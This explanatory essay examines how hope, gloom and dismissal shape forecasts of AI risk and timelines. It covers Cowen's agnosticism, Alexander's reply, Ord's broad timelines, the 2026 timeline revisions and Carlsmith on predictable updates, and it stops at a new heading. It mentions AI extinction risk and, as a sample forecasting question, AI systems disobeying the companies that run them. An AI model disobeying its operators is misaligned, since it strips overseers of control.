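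Anna has made an honest mistake, and an hour with a current model would probably correct it. Boris has a financial interest and may privately think the chance is 50%. Chen is loyal to a group and will probably change his mind when his colleagues do. Only Dora is coping. Most real people have a mixture of these reasons. 5% could still turn out to be a good forecast.

Many rosy forecasts need no emotional explanation. *Looking on the (B)right Side of Life* used a large national survey to study how realistic people were about their finances. People with the highest cognitive ability were 22% more likely to be realistic than those with the lowest, and 35% less likely to be extremely optimistic. But they were also 53% more likely to be extremely pessimistic.

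### How hope relieves distress

In 1980 the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students how their chances of experiencing 42 events compared with their classmates'. On the whole, they thought they were more likely than average to experience the good events and less likely the bad ones. They couldn't all be right, and Weinstein called the pattern unrealistic optimism.

Such results can be misleading, because most people can have a below-average risk. If nine students each have a 5% chance of some illness and the tenth has a 55% chance, the average is 10%, and nine of the ten are right to say theirs is lower. The answers show an error only when they are too hopeful for the group as a whole.

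Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown argued in 1988 that unrealistic optimism helps people stay well. They grouped it with an overly flattering self-image and an exaggerated sense of control, and called all three positive illusions. *Development and validation of the openness to the future scale* (Botella, Molinari and colleagues, 2018) summarises the research that followed. Moderately depressed people tend to lack these illusions, and people who overestimate their control report less pain and less depression. Botella and colleagues regard the illusions as a useful way of coping, particularly under threat.

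The evidence that the illusions cause well-being is weaker, since depression could also remove the illusions. *Looking on the (B)right Side of Life* cites recent findings that realists may be the happiest. The illusions are also mostly about a person's own life, so they don't directly explain why someone would be hopeful about AI's effects on the world.

### How gloom relieves distress

Defensive pessimists set low expectations and then think through everything that could go wrong. Julie Norem and Nancy Cantor described the strategy in the 1980s. In a later experiment, Stacie Spencer and Norem had students throw darts after one of several mental exercises. Defensive pessimists threw best after imagining mishaps and how they would recover from them, while habitual optimists threw best after relaxing. In FARSIGHT's *Why We Feel the Future Differently*, an interview with two neuroscientists,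 Ewa Lombard says that defensive pessimists took more precautions during the COVID pandemic and had fewer positive tests. Their pessimism reduces anxiety by giving them something to do, but it can make their forecasts poor because they set their expectations low on purpose.

People also brace for bad news. James Shepperd and colleagues (1996) asked students to predict an exam grade at several points. The students' predictions were too high a month before the exam and too low moments before they got their grades. They had learned nothing new about their answers while they waited, so the final drop in their predictions is hard to explain as an honest correction. A low guess softens the disappointment of a bad grade. If people brace for AI in the same way, they should become gloomier as they come to think the decisive moment is near, even without new evidence about how it will go.

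A third reason is that doubt itself can be unpleasant. *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans* (de Berker, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016) tested this with a guessing game. On each of 320 trials, 45 people saw one of two rocks and guessed whether a snake was under it. Whenever there was a snake, they got a painful electric shock to the hand, even if they had guessed correctly. The odds for each rock changed every 26 to 38 trials, so the players had to keep relearning them. Every few trials, they rated how stressed they felt.

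If a player's estimated chance of a shock is p, her uncertainty about that trial is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50%, 0.09 at 90% and zero at 100%. When uncertainty was high, players felt most stressed, their pupils widened and their skin conducted electricity better. Recent shocks added to the stress. But other things being equal, a player who was nearly sure of a shock was calmer than one who thought the chance was 50%. By this formula, moving from 50% to either 90% or 10% reduces uncertainty by almost two-thirds, so a confident pessimist would get the same relief from doubt as a confident optimist.

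Applying this to AI takes some caution. The shocks were brief, and the players knew they would survive them. The researchers also measured uncertainty about what the odds were and about how quickly they were changing. Uncertainty about the next outcome predicted the stress ratings best, and the researchers found no evidence that the other two kinds improved the prediction. With AI, the most important uncertainty is about the odds themselves, because people disagree about what they are and even about how to work them out. The experiment provides the least evidence about that kind of uncertainty.

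### How dismissal relieves distress

A person can also avoid distress by not taking a threat seriously. In *Thinking about the future of AI shouldn’t feel like choosing options* (2026), the blogger Andy Masley describes walking past his local café and bookstore in Washington and feeling that AI risk could never touch anything so solid. He is an upbeat person who likes technology, and he admits that expecting catastrophe doesn't suit the kind of person he wants to be. His reluctance is partly about self-image and only partly about avoiding distress. He thinks the same impulse would have led him to play down the world wars. But he has acted against it at least once. About a week and a half before COVID closed the school where he taught, he told his pupils to start taking their things home every day.

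Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer looked for this kind of dismissal in a 2011 experiment on climate change. They gave students news articles about global warming that began the same way but ended either bleakly or with possible solutions. Students who strongly believed that the world is fair became more sceptical about warming after reading the bleak ending, which conflicted with that belief but gave them no reason to doubt the science.

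If people dismiss threats because they feel helpless, optimists should be less likely to dismiss them. Fenton‐O'Creevy and Furnham (2025) tested this in *Who's Interested in Global Warming?* with 819 adults, who rated their own optimism and how seriously they took global warming. More optimistic people did take it more seriously, but the correlation was only 0.12, or about 1.4% of the variation. The link was clearest among right-leaning people and disappeared among the most liberal.

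Assuming that little will change is also a good habit for most short-range questions, so someone who expects AI to fizzle out may be following a rule that has worked for her before.

### From distress to overconfidence

Put together, these findings suggest the following argument:

1. It is distressing not to know whether a serious threat will come true.
2. A confident forecast, hopeful or gloomy, relieves some of the distress.
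3. People hold on to beliefs that bring relief and look harder for reasons to support them.
4. Some people therefore become more confident about AI than their evidence justifies.

The snake game supports the first premise, at least for short-lived pain. For AI, the evidence consists of clinical descriptions and correlations. The psychiatric review *Artificial intelligence anxiety* (Jo, 2026) lists unpredictability and loss of control among the sources of distress about AI. It cites a survey of 217 Romanian adults in which stress from AI technology accounted for about 12% of the variation in anxiety. The researchers surveyed everyone only once, so anxiety may instead make people find AI more stressful. Jo also cautions that the evidence on causes is limited.

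The second premise has the least support. If hope relieved anxiety about AI, hopeful people should be noticeably less anxious. *Artificial intelligence literacy, rather than artificial intelligence anxiety* (2026), a survey of physiotherapy students, found only a weak link. Anxiety about AI accounted for about 2% of the variation in how optimistic students were about their careers, and AI literacy for about 16%. On the pessimistic side, *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* describes the "utterly crushing weight" of expecting to lose everyone within a decade or two, so its author evidently didn't find certainty soothing. A forecast of doom may remove doubt while adding grief, and the snake game doesn't show which effect is larger.

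The evidence for the third premise comes mainly from medicine, exams and climate change. The nearest finding about AI is in *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), whose participants thought that people they knew well were much less likely than the general US population to use chatbots for writing messages. The paper suggests that participants may want to think well of their friends, and calls the evidence for this suggestive. Participants may also simply know their friends' habits. The question was about what people do now, not what AI will do later.

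AI forecasters have sometimes been overconfident, and they have erred in both directions. But a Brier score only measures the size of an error, so it doesn't show why the forecaster made it.

### Other people's jobs

Surveys about work come closest to showing motivated forecasts of AI. The Boston Fed's *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* found that in December 2025, 10% of US workers were worried about losing their own job to AI, while 60% expected layoffs or fewer workers in their industry. Fortune (2026) reports a similar gap in other polls, where 18% of US workers thought new technology was likely to eliminate their job within five years, while about six in ten voters expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates.

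People can expect layoffs in their industry and still expect to keep their own jobs without being in denial. If ten of an industry's 100 workers will lose their jobs to AI, all 100 can correctly predict layoffs, and each can correctly think that she will probably be fine. The Boston Fed's questions also measured different things, since one was about worry and the other about expectations. A better test would be to ask every worker for the chance that she will lose her job, then compare the average answer with the share of jobs that disappear. If no one is fooling herself, the two should be roughly equal. An average of 3% in an industry that loses 10% of its jobs would be evidence of unrealistic optimism.

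People's fears also seem to follow their exposure to AI, which we wouldn't expect if they were simply in denial. *What is Work For?* (2026) found that 40% of white-collar workers thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace them within ten years, against 29% of manual and service workers. In the Boston Fed's survey, the share worried about their own jobs doubled in a year, and among people with doctorates it rose from zero to 14%. Worry was most common among those who neither agreed nor disagreed that AI had made them more productive. About 21% of them feared for their jobs, compared with 6% of both those who strongly agreed and those who strongly disagreed. The researchers suspect that this group had handed tasks to AI without gaining much from it, which would be a good reason to worry.

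### What each side says about the other

Accusations about motives are common in debates about AI. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng argues that warnings of extinction can benefit the people who make them. Large companies can use them to get governments to regulate their competitors, and founders can impress investors with talk of a product powerful enough to destroy the world. Ng also describes how someone can get attention for a mild warning, give a stronger one, and then feel bound to be consistent. Most of these motives are interests rather than ways of coping. Ng grants that a particular person's motives are hard to guess and says he prefers to argue about policies on their merits.

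*Consider chilling out in 2028*, a 2025 forum post, suggests that predicting doom may be a way of coping for some people, who carry old emotional pain and express it by describing a horrifying world. The author doesn't deny that AI is dangerous, and he accepts that his theory may be wrong and would be hard to disprove. He therefore proposes checking in January 2028. If dread has kept growing by then but nothing terrible has happened, he thinks the community should seriously consider that its distress has another source. One reader replied that people with fairly short timelines mostly give dates around 2032 to 2037, so an uneventful 2028 would be consistent with roughly 80% of forecasts. It would also be weak evidence about how dangerous superintelligence would be once built.

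The people most often accused of pessimism about AI reject the label. *Are you just pessimistic?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that the book's authors are more hopeful than most people about nuclear power, genetic engineering and human nature. They in turn call it wishful thinking to imagine superintelligence turning out well, and compare it to predicting that in 200 years there will be exactly eight whales, all purple. Anyone can invent hundreds of stories that end this way, they argue, but the outcome is too specific to happen unless somebody powerful is aiming for it. Critics can reply that good outcomes may not be so specific, since companies are trying to build AI that people can use. This disagreement is about how AI works, so neither side's temperament can settle it.

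A third camp rejects both sides. In *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (2026), a reading list for anxious friends and relatives, the linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors Alex Hanna and Decca Muldowney call doomers and boosters "two sides of the same coin" because both think powerful AI is inevitable. A hostile reader could say that this view also offers relief. A writer at The Argument, an online magazine, criticises people who hate AI and conclude that it won't matter, and people who like progress and conclude that it will go smoothly. The writer reviewed predictions for 2025 and found that those based on such feelings had done badly.

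### Judging a forecast by its motive

A forecast can be true whatever the forecaster's motive for believing it, just as someone who believes she is ill because she is terrified of illness may still be ill. Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy, and anyone can use it against anyone. The coping theory makes this especially easy because it can explain hope, gloom and indifference equally well. Even "nobody knows" can comfort someone who would rather not decide. A theory that fits every forecast gives us no reason to doubt a particular one, unless it also predicts who will be biased and when.

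A person's motive for holding a belief affects how much evidence her opinion provides. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a certain job will survive AI, and someone who knows the job well says it will. If she has no stake in it, she might say so 90% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. Your credence should rise to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%. If she does the job herself and is frightened, she might still say so 90% of the time when it is true, but also 80% of the time when it is false. Your credence should rise only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. Her fear makes her opinion very weak evidence that the job will survive, but it doesn't make her opinion evidence that the job will disappear. If she gives an argument, you can check it without trusting her.

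Arguments about AI can be compared fairly easily without guessing at motives. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to break down what guests said on Lex Fridman's podcast into premises and conclusions. They compared 9,182 pairs of hopeful and gloomy arguments about existential risk and found that the conclusions clashed in 82% of them. The two sides disagreed mainly about what will happen and what causes what, and rarely about present facts. For example, the AI scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what current systems are like, but they differ over how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Koçak and colleagues make no claims about why the guests argue as they do, and what people say on a podcast may not be what convinced them. But people can investigate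 how fast AI will improve regardless of what LeCun and Yampolskiy feel.

### Hope and calm without self-deception

Although feelings can distort forecasts, an accurate forecaster of a dangerous technology need not be miserable. *Ozy in Asterisk on coping with AI doom* describes people who expect AI to kill them fairly soon and are calm about it. One of them, Matthew Gray, has multiple sclerosis and regards AI as a third terminal condition, after ageing and his illness. Ozy objected that someone who could expect another 47 years would be upset to find she had five. The interviewees answered that nobody had ever guaranteed her those 47 years.

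Not everyone found this convincing. A reader who hoped that his work would outlast him pointed out that extinction would destroy the work too. Another wondered whether the interviewees truly believed in doom, since they had made such ordinary changes to their lives, but added that people who are unsure of the date have good reason to avoid drastic changes. *the cozy catastrophists of cosplay doomerism* describes the calm as so odd that it read like satire. None of this bears on whether the forecast is accurate. Gray deals with his fear by changing how he thinks about death, which he can do without changing his estimate of the danger. The treatments for AI anxiety that Jo reviews similarly aim to help patients see the threats realistically and tolerate uncertainty, without promising them that AI is safe.

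Hope can also be reasonable. *Rational Optimism* notes that better-educated and better-off people are more optimistic on average, and suggests that their greater resources give them grounds to be. People can act hopefully without believing that success is likely. *On optimism and pessimism* (2024), a post on Olle Häggström's blog, recommends forming a well-calibrated view of the future and then working on the assumption that our actions affect what happens. Raising the chance of a good outcome from 10% to 11% does as much good as raising it from 90% to 91%.

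Distress may sometimes be useful. In the snake game, players whose stress followed the uncertainty more closely also guessed better (the correlation was 0.37). This fits the idea that stress helps people pay attention when they have something to learn, though it doesn't prove that stress helped these players.

### Testing your own forecast

Forecasters have trouble seeing their own motives through introspection, but a few questions can expose them. The answers can't establish whether the forecast is true.

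**Would the opposite evidence have changed the forecast?** In 1992 Peter Ditto and David Lopez had students test their own saliva for an enzyme, using a strip that was plain yellow paper and never changed colour. Students who believed that an unchanged strip was bad news waited longer to accept the result, and were more likely to repeat the test, than students who believed it was good news. A forecaster can guard against this by writing down in advance how she will respond to each result. Suppose she gives a 40% chance that AI will automate most office work by 2032, and thinks the next major test of AI agents is equally likely to go well or badly. If a good result would raise her estimate to 60%, a bad one must lower it to 20%, because the two have to average 40%. If she would explain away the bad result and stay at 40%, her forecast depends on which result she wants.

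**Does the forecast change when the stakes are removed?** A translator who is frightened of what AI will do to her job can forecast what it will do to bookkeepers in another country, then ask what makes translators different. There may be a good answer, such as clients who need a person to take legal responsibility for the text. If she can't find one, she should bring the two forecasts closer together. Everyone has a stake in whether humans go extinct, but people can forecast a less frightening part of that question, such as how often companies will notice within a week that an AI system has disobeyed them.

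**Does the forecast excuse inaction?** "It will be fine" and "nothing can stop it" both let a person carry on as before. Either could be true, but people should be wary of a forecast that excuses them from something they already didn't want to do. Pessimism about cooperation can also help make cooperation fail, just as a belief that AGI is inevitable can set off a race. *On optimism and pessimism* adds that pessimism about the technical problem of controlling AI is less likely to be self-fulfilling, since researchers would probably still find the problem interesting. People whose work depends on alarm should instead ask whether their forecast justifies what they already wanted to do.

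**Is its confidence greater than its reasons?** To go from 50% to 95%, a forecaster needs evidence that is 19 times as likely if she is right as if she is wrong. She can list her reasons and ask whether they are that strong, counting reasons that depend on one another as one. *(Somewhat) More Optimistic*, whose writer co-wrote a book on AI risk, describes such a mismatch. A professional risk analyst had calculated a 12.8% chance of extinction by 2070 for the book, yet doom seemed inevitable to the writer. About a month before writing the piece, the writer began to feel more hopeful, couldn't say why, and was bothered by it. Neither mood came with a reason to think the 12.8% figure was wrong.

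## What humility about the future does and does not justify

In March 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen called almost all reactions to AI "copes", whether from optimists or pessimists. He recommended admitting that nobody can foresee where such a technology will lead.

People who ask for humility about AI can mean different things. Suppose a journalist asks three ministers when AI will transform the economy. The finance minister says it could take anywhere from three to fifty years, and gives odds. The health minister says he is no expert and defers to those who are. The education minister says nobody can know, and declines to answer.

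The finance minister has made a forecast that people can score. The health minister has adopted other people's forecast, so he will be about as accurate as they are. The education minister can't be proved wrong, but she still has to decide what to teach children who will start work in 2040, and any curriculum suits some futures better than others.

### Cowen's radical agnosticism

Cowen made the case for the education minister's answer in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). Most living Americans, he wrote, have known only a world that their country dominated and in which technology never changed radically. He expected AI to end the technological calm, and thought that events in Ukraine and Taiwan might end American dominance too. In outline, he argued:

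1. Nobody at the start of the printing press or of fossil fuels had much idea of the changes they would bring. People can forecast the short-term effects of a radical technology, imperfectly, but not the later ones.
2. AI is a technology of this kind, so every specific scenario for it is unlikely, including human extinction.
3. Destroying things is easier than creating them, and a story in which the world ends is easier to tell than one in which it holds together. People who argue about AI from a blank slate will therefore grow gloomier the longer they go on, and will come to think they can predict what they can't.
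4. The old stability is ending anyway, so nobody can choose to stand still.
5. AI offers immense benefits, and if America waits, China may build it first. America should therefore "take the plunge".

Cowen supported safety research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend, and had funded some of it through his grant programme.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

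Scott Alexander's reply in Astral Codex Ten, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, describes the fallacy as arguing that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. He imagines astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. Nobody could say what it would do, but that would be a poor reason to stop worrying about it.

He tried to find a better argument in Cowen's post and came up with three candidates, none of which satisfied him.

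Forecasters need an argument for the reference class they use to estimate the risk that AI will kill everybody. They can pick a reassuring one, such as past inventions, or an alarming one, such as the arrival of a more capable species. Some argue that we should assume a very low risk until somebody produces strong evidence, because hardly anything has ever threatened to kill everybody. But that record includes no AI more capable than people, since nobody has built one.

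Another mistaken argument is that extinction is unlikely because it is only one of many possibilities. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries, traders, or long dead. If we gave a hundred such stories equal weight, the chance that they kill us would seem to be 1%, and we could halve it by thinking of a hundred more. By the same reasoning, we could change the odds of a rise in unemployment by dividing up the alternatives differently.

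Humility about the future does not justify treating an unproven danger as zero risk. Alexander recalls doctors saying early in the COVID pandemic that there was no evidence of the virus spreading between people. Nobody had yet studied the question, so there was no evidence either way.

The starship example shows that ignorance doesn't mean we're safe, but the ship would frighten us largely because of what we do know. Its builders can travel between stars, which we can't, and it is heading for us. A faint radio signal from a distant galaxy might be just as mysterious, yet it would alarm hardly anyone. So ignorance doesn't mean we're in danger either, and people who worry about AI need to give reasons, such as its growing abilities. Alexander put the risk of extinction at 33%, but his reply to Cowen doesn't defend that number. He also recommends assigning a 50% probability to any claim we are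 totally uncertain about, which has the same flaw as counting stories.

### A better argument for Cowen

Cowen's third step contains a stronger argument than any of the three Alexander considered. A convincing story is weak evidence for a claim if people would have found such a story whether or not the claim was true.

Suppose a woman who gives AI catastrophe a 5% chance spends a month reading and arguing about it, and finds a case for the danger that she can't fault. Suppose also that she would find such a case 90% of the time if the danger is real, and 60% of the time if it isn't, since clever people on the internet would still produce one. The case is then only 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real, so she should go from 5% to about 7%. If she goes to 50%, she has treated the case as 19 times as likely and talked herself into an illusion of predictability much like the one Cowen describes.

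This argument doesn't justify refusing to forecast. A forecaster who should stay close to her initial estimate still has to make one. She can also check whether each step in a story is true, rather than just count convincing stories. The discount applies equally to hopeful stories if they are easy to come by.

Cowen is also right that most specific scenarios are unlikely, and some of the people he was criticising agree. When Eli Lifland and his co-authors wrote *AI 2027*, they had to choose one account of what a powerful AI would come to want. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he recalls giving that account a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%, and says that anything so specific will be unlikely.

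But unlikely stories can add up to a likely outcome. If there are twenty mutually exclusive ways for AI to cause a catastrophe, each with a 2% chance, the chance of a catastrophe is 40%. Cowen treats extinction as one distant possibility among many, but it is a category containing many stories, and so is "people stay in control". We can't tell which category is more likely from the fact that every story in both is improbable.

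The historical examples have a similar weakness, because being unable to predict details doesn't mean people can't predict anything. Nobody in 1450 could have predicted the Reformation, but a thoughtful printer might have predicted that books would get much cheaper and that rulers would find it harder to control what people read. This is easy to say in hindsight, and we don't know how many equally sensible predictions would have failed.

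Cowen's argument for going ahead also depends on forecasts of his own. He expected AI to do considerably more good than harm, thought it might extend American dominance, and ruled out international cooperation. If nobody can see that far ahead, he can't make those forecasts either. He is right that slowing down also has unknown consequences, so uncertainty alone is not an argument for or against it. A government choosing between a faster and a slower path has to compare what is likely to happen on each.

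That May, he gave a different reason. In the podcast episode described in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023), he argued that the worriers had not made a convincing enough case and were too ready to give the state more power over an uncertain risk. This is a serious argument about freedom, and someone could accept it whether they put the risk at 1% or 10%. Alexander's most useful complaint is that Cowen never says how high he thinks the risk is. Cowen calls extinction a "distant possibility", which sounds both open-minded about the danger and unworried by it.

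### Ord's broad timelines

Toby Ord, writing for Forethought in 2026, defends the finance minister's answer. He thinks it is a mistake for most of us to argue over short versus long timelines, and that we should have broad ones.

His first reason is that well-informed people still disagree. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything was most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work was 2045. Both sides have responded to evidence, and even the long timelines are much shorter than they used to be. To be confident in a narrow range of dates, you would have to think that the people outside it are very unlikely to see things more clearly than you do. But if they are your equals, they will see things more clearly about half the time. The forecasters also come from different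 fields, and no single person can judge everything they know.

Ord's other reason is that the forecasters are unsure themselves. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a leading figure among those who expect AI early, gave expert-level AI only a 27% chance of arriving by 2028, the year he considered most likely, and a 10% chance of taking more than 25 years. In a set of leading estimates from 2023 that Ord reproduces, every 80% interval is at least 50 years wide. Ord's own 80% interval for transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years.

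Ord suggests that you could do a lot worse than combine the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Erdil. An invented example shows what combining does:

| Forecaster | By the end of 2030 | 2031–2050 | After 2050, or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Middle | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Late | 5% | 45% | 50% |
| Average of the three | 35% | 40% | 25% |

The average of the three forecasts gives similar dates to the middle forecaster's, but with more probability at both ends. Someone who can't tell which of the three is right should be less sure than the middle forecaster.

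Ord warns policymakers against two ways of misusing this uncertainty. The first is to pick a favourite date from the range. He imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and who carries on as though it won't because the experts also consider no eruption credible. A mayor who reasoned this way for five years, with the chance staying at 20% each year, would face a 67% chance of an eruption in that time.

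The second is to wait for the uncertainty to clear. Ord thinks it probably won't clear until the events arrive, when only crude responses will be left. Some evidence does come earlier, as the rest of 2026 showed, but it may not leave much time to respond.

### The revisions of 2026

Kokotajlo's forecast is already out of date. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. An automated coder is AI good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The update also moved the group's medians for expert-level AI about a year and a half earlier. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made their dates slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and reported feeling somewhat more confident.

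The largest change came in November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues reported that Kokotajlo had until then given a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. The term means roughly an AI that a company would choose over the best human research team in the world. The whole group now thought one would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. For expert-level AI, even the lowest new estimate, 35% before 2028, is higher than the 27% that Kokotajlo had given for a later deadline in Ord's example.

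Other people read the same assessment and came to different conclusions. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, moved strongly towards earlier dates, but only moderately towards thinking that AI progress would keep accelerating after AI takes over the research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at not far below 50%, and worried that some people were overreacting.

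In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) says he grew uncomfortable with having largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer. He points out that METR studied how far AI is automating AI research, while people with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from an AI that excels at AI research to one that beats experts at everything. They doubt it because that step may require data from fields where it is slow to collect. METR's assessment contains no evidence on that step.

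Ord's premise still holds, because informed people disagreed both before and after the new evidence. But the range of their views shifted, so even a broad forecast made in the spring needed revising by the winter.

### When to defer to other forecasters

Ord's argument from disagreement works best if the people who disagree are peers, about equally well informed and equally good at weighing evidence. Kokotajlo and Lifland come close. They built a forecasting model together and look at the same data, yet Lifland's dates are later. The AI Futures Project traces part of the gap to the different numbers they put into the model. For the arrival of the automated coder, it guesses that the biggest consideration outside the model is "a pure vibes-level difference". Kokotajlo feels that progress in coding agents leads there by 2027 or 2028, while Lifland's instinct is that it will take longer. On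 that point, neither seems to have a fact that the other lacks. An outsider with no better instinct of her own has little reason to side with either of them, so averaging their forecasts seems sensible.

Many people in the debate are not peers. The METR team saw internal evidence at Anthropic that the company removed from the published report, so outsiders have good reason to give weight to the team's judgement of it. But METR also says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it. An outsider who defers to the METR team should therefore adopt its uncertainty as well as its central estimate. And if Tadepalli is right, the outsider should defer to the team about AI research but look elsewhere for views about superintelligence.

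She also needs to know whether the forecasters reached their views independently. Suppose she starts at 50% on some claim, and two experts who also started at 50% have each moved to 70%. If they moved because of separate pieces of evidence, each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3. Together they bring her to 49/58, or about 84%, which is higher than either expert's estimate. If both experts moved because they read the same report, she should stop at 70%.

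The best-known AI forecasters read much of the same material and one another's drafts. Cotra thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on her November post about METR's assessment, and all three commented on *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an analysis by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. This is good practice and probably catches mistakes, but it makes their agreement weaker evidence than it seems. If the errors of ten forecasters have a pairwise correlation of 0.6, averaging their forecasts is only as good as averaging those of 10/(1 + 9 × 0.6), or about 1.6, independent forecasters.

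Averaging forecasts can't remove an error that nearly all forecasters share. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd. For the most part, only the heads of AI companies had been too optimistic, and only slightly. A reader who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

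So the health minister would have been more accurate if he had deferred to the people with the most to gain from his believing them. That doesn't mean he should defer to them now, because a period of unexpectedly fast progress makes anyone who always predicts fast progress look good, and a slow period would have made them look bad. The company leaders' bolder predictions are still unresolved. Redwood Research thought Anthropic's forecast of very powerful AI by early 2027 was unlikely to come true. It gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but regretted that the forecast was so imprecise and that Anthropic hadn't said what it expected to happen before then.

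### What a very wide forecast still says

Ord's forecast is useful even though its range runs from 3 years to 100. It implies about a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives within five years. That is incompatible with the view that it is certainly decades away, and with Amodei's view that something similar will almost certainly be here by 2030. People can also score Ord's forecast, which they can't do with Cowen's "distant possibility".

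A wide forecast still implies something about the near term. The probabilities have to add up to 100%, so a forecaster who spreads them over a century has less to give to the next few years. Ord's interval starts three years out, which means he gave no more than a 10% chance to arrival before about 2029. Kokotajlo's group now gives at least 35% to expert-level AI before 2028. The forecasts differ partly because Ord's version of transformative AI must already be doubling the pace of scientific progress, and partly because new evidence arrived between them. But somebody who adopts Ord's range because it seems modest is also adopting a fairly confident view that AI this transformative won't arrive in the next two years.

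If a forecaster has good evidence for an early date, widening her range to look humble makes her less accurate, just as a weather forecaster would be less accurate if he said 50% every day. Disagreement among experts justifies a wide range only to the extent that she can't tell which of them is right.

### Changes of mind you can see coming

An education minister who expects future evidence to raise her estimate of the risk from AI has set her present estimate too low. This is true even if she sounds modest when she says that she puts the risk very low for now and will take it more seriously when the evidence comes in.

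The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained why in an essay he wrote soon after GPT-4 came out, when many people were becoming more worried about AI each time a better model appeared. A rational person's credence today must equal the average of the credences she might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she is at 20% now and sees an even chance of rising to 30%, she must also see an even chance of falling to 10%:

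½ × 30% + ½ × 10% = 20%

If she instead thought her estimate was equally likely to rise to 30% or stay at 20%, the average would be 25%, so she should raise her estimate to 25% today.

Carlsmith shows that a forecaster can often predict which way her confidence will move. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, should be 99% sure of becoming more confident. The small chance of a very large fall in her confidence balances the large chance of a very small rise.

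He borrows another case from Katja Grace. You are in a boat, and you think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign after the first mile will say so. Of the waterfalls you might meet, 10% are big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is now 8%. There is an 80% chance that you will pass the first mile without seeing the sign, and your risk will then be 10%. So you should expect to become more worried, even though you also expect to survive. Someone who thinks that advanced AI is likely, and that it will probably turn out well, may be in the same position. But the rise has to be small. If you jump to 50% when you don't see the sign, either you have learned something else or your 8% was wrong.

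Carlsmith found a mistake like this in his own work. In a report on AI risk, he had put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65%. Together these implied a risk of 5/65, or about 8%, if such systems were built. When he imagined facing machines that surpassed people in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant, so he decided that the 5% was too low.

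He thinks this happens because distant dangers don't feel real. In another of his examples, somebody is 80% sure that GPT-6, then still hypothetical, will be "scary smart". If it is, she will put the chance of doom at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Her overall estimate now should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. But for now she guesses that even a scary model would only raise her estimate to 20%, so she says 18%. She might then agree that, if the scary model appears, she will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom. She expects the ticket to be worth $20 at that point, but she will value it at $50 when the time comes.

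The rule only applies if a forecaster trusts her future judgement. A man with a phobia of flying knows he will think a crash far more likely once he is on the plane, and he shouldn't raise his estimate now to match. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self about AI because he will have seen much more of it by then, but he calls this a judgement call. He also says he should take it just as seriously if his future self turns out to be less afraid.

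The rule limits how far expected news can move a forecaster. Suppose she gave a 20% chance to superintelligence by 2030, and thought it 70% likely that METR would find AI speeding up research at Anthropic as much as it did. Even if her estimate would have dropped to zero without that finding, the finding can't raise it above 20/0.7, or about 29%. If it rose to 50%, her earlier probabilities must have been inconsistent. Mowshowitz suspects that many of November's changes of mind were of this kind, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing how fast their work was going. Kokotajlo and Lifland's change of mind is easier to justify, since under their model the chance of a speed-up that large had been less than 4%.

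Critics could still ask why all three of the group's revisions in 2026 moved its dates earlier. Three tosses of a fair coin all land the same way one time in four, so this is weak evidence of bias. The group had also moved its dates later during 2025. If the next several revisions also move the dates earlier, chance will become a poor explanation.

A similar limit applies to people who are nearly sure that AI is safe. They should see at most a 1 in 10 chance that their estimate of the risk will one day be ten times as high, because a greater chance would by itself make the average of their possible future estimates higher than their current one. Carlsmith applies this to the philosopher David Thorstad, who had put the risk at about one in five million. Somebody with that estimate should see no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever reaching one in 500. The education minister may find that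 hard to accept if she can easily imagine a future model, or a letter from worried scientists, raising her estimate to 1%. The same reasoning applies to people who are 99.99% sure of catastrophe, who should see at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

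## Why speculate in detail, and how detail misleads

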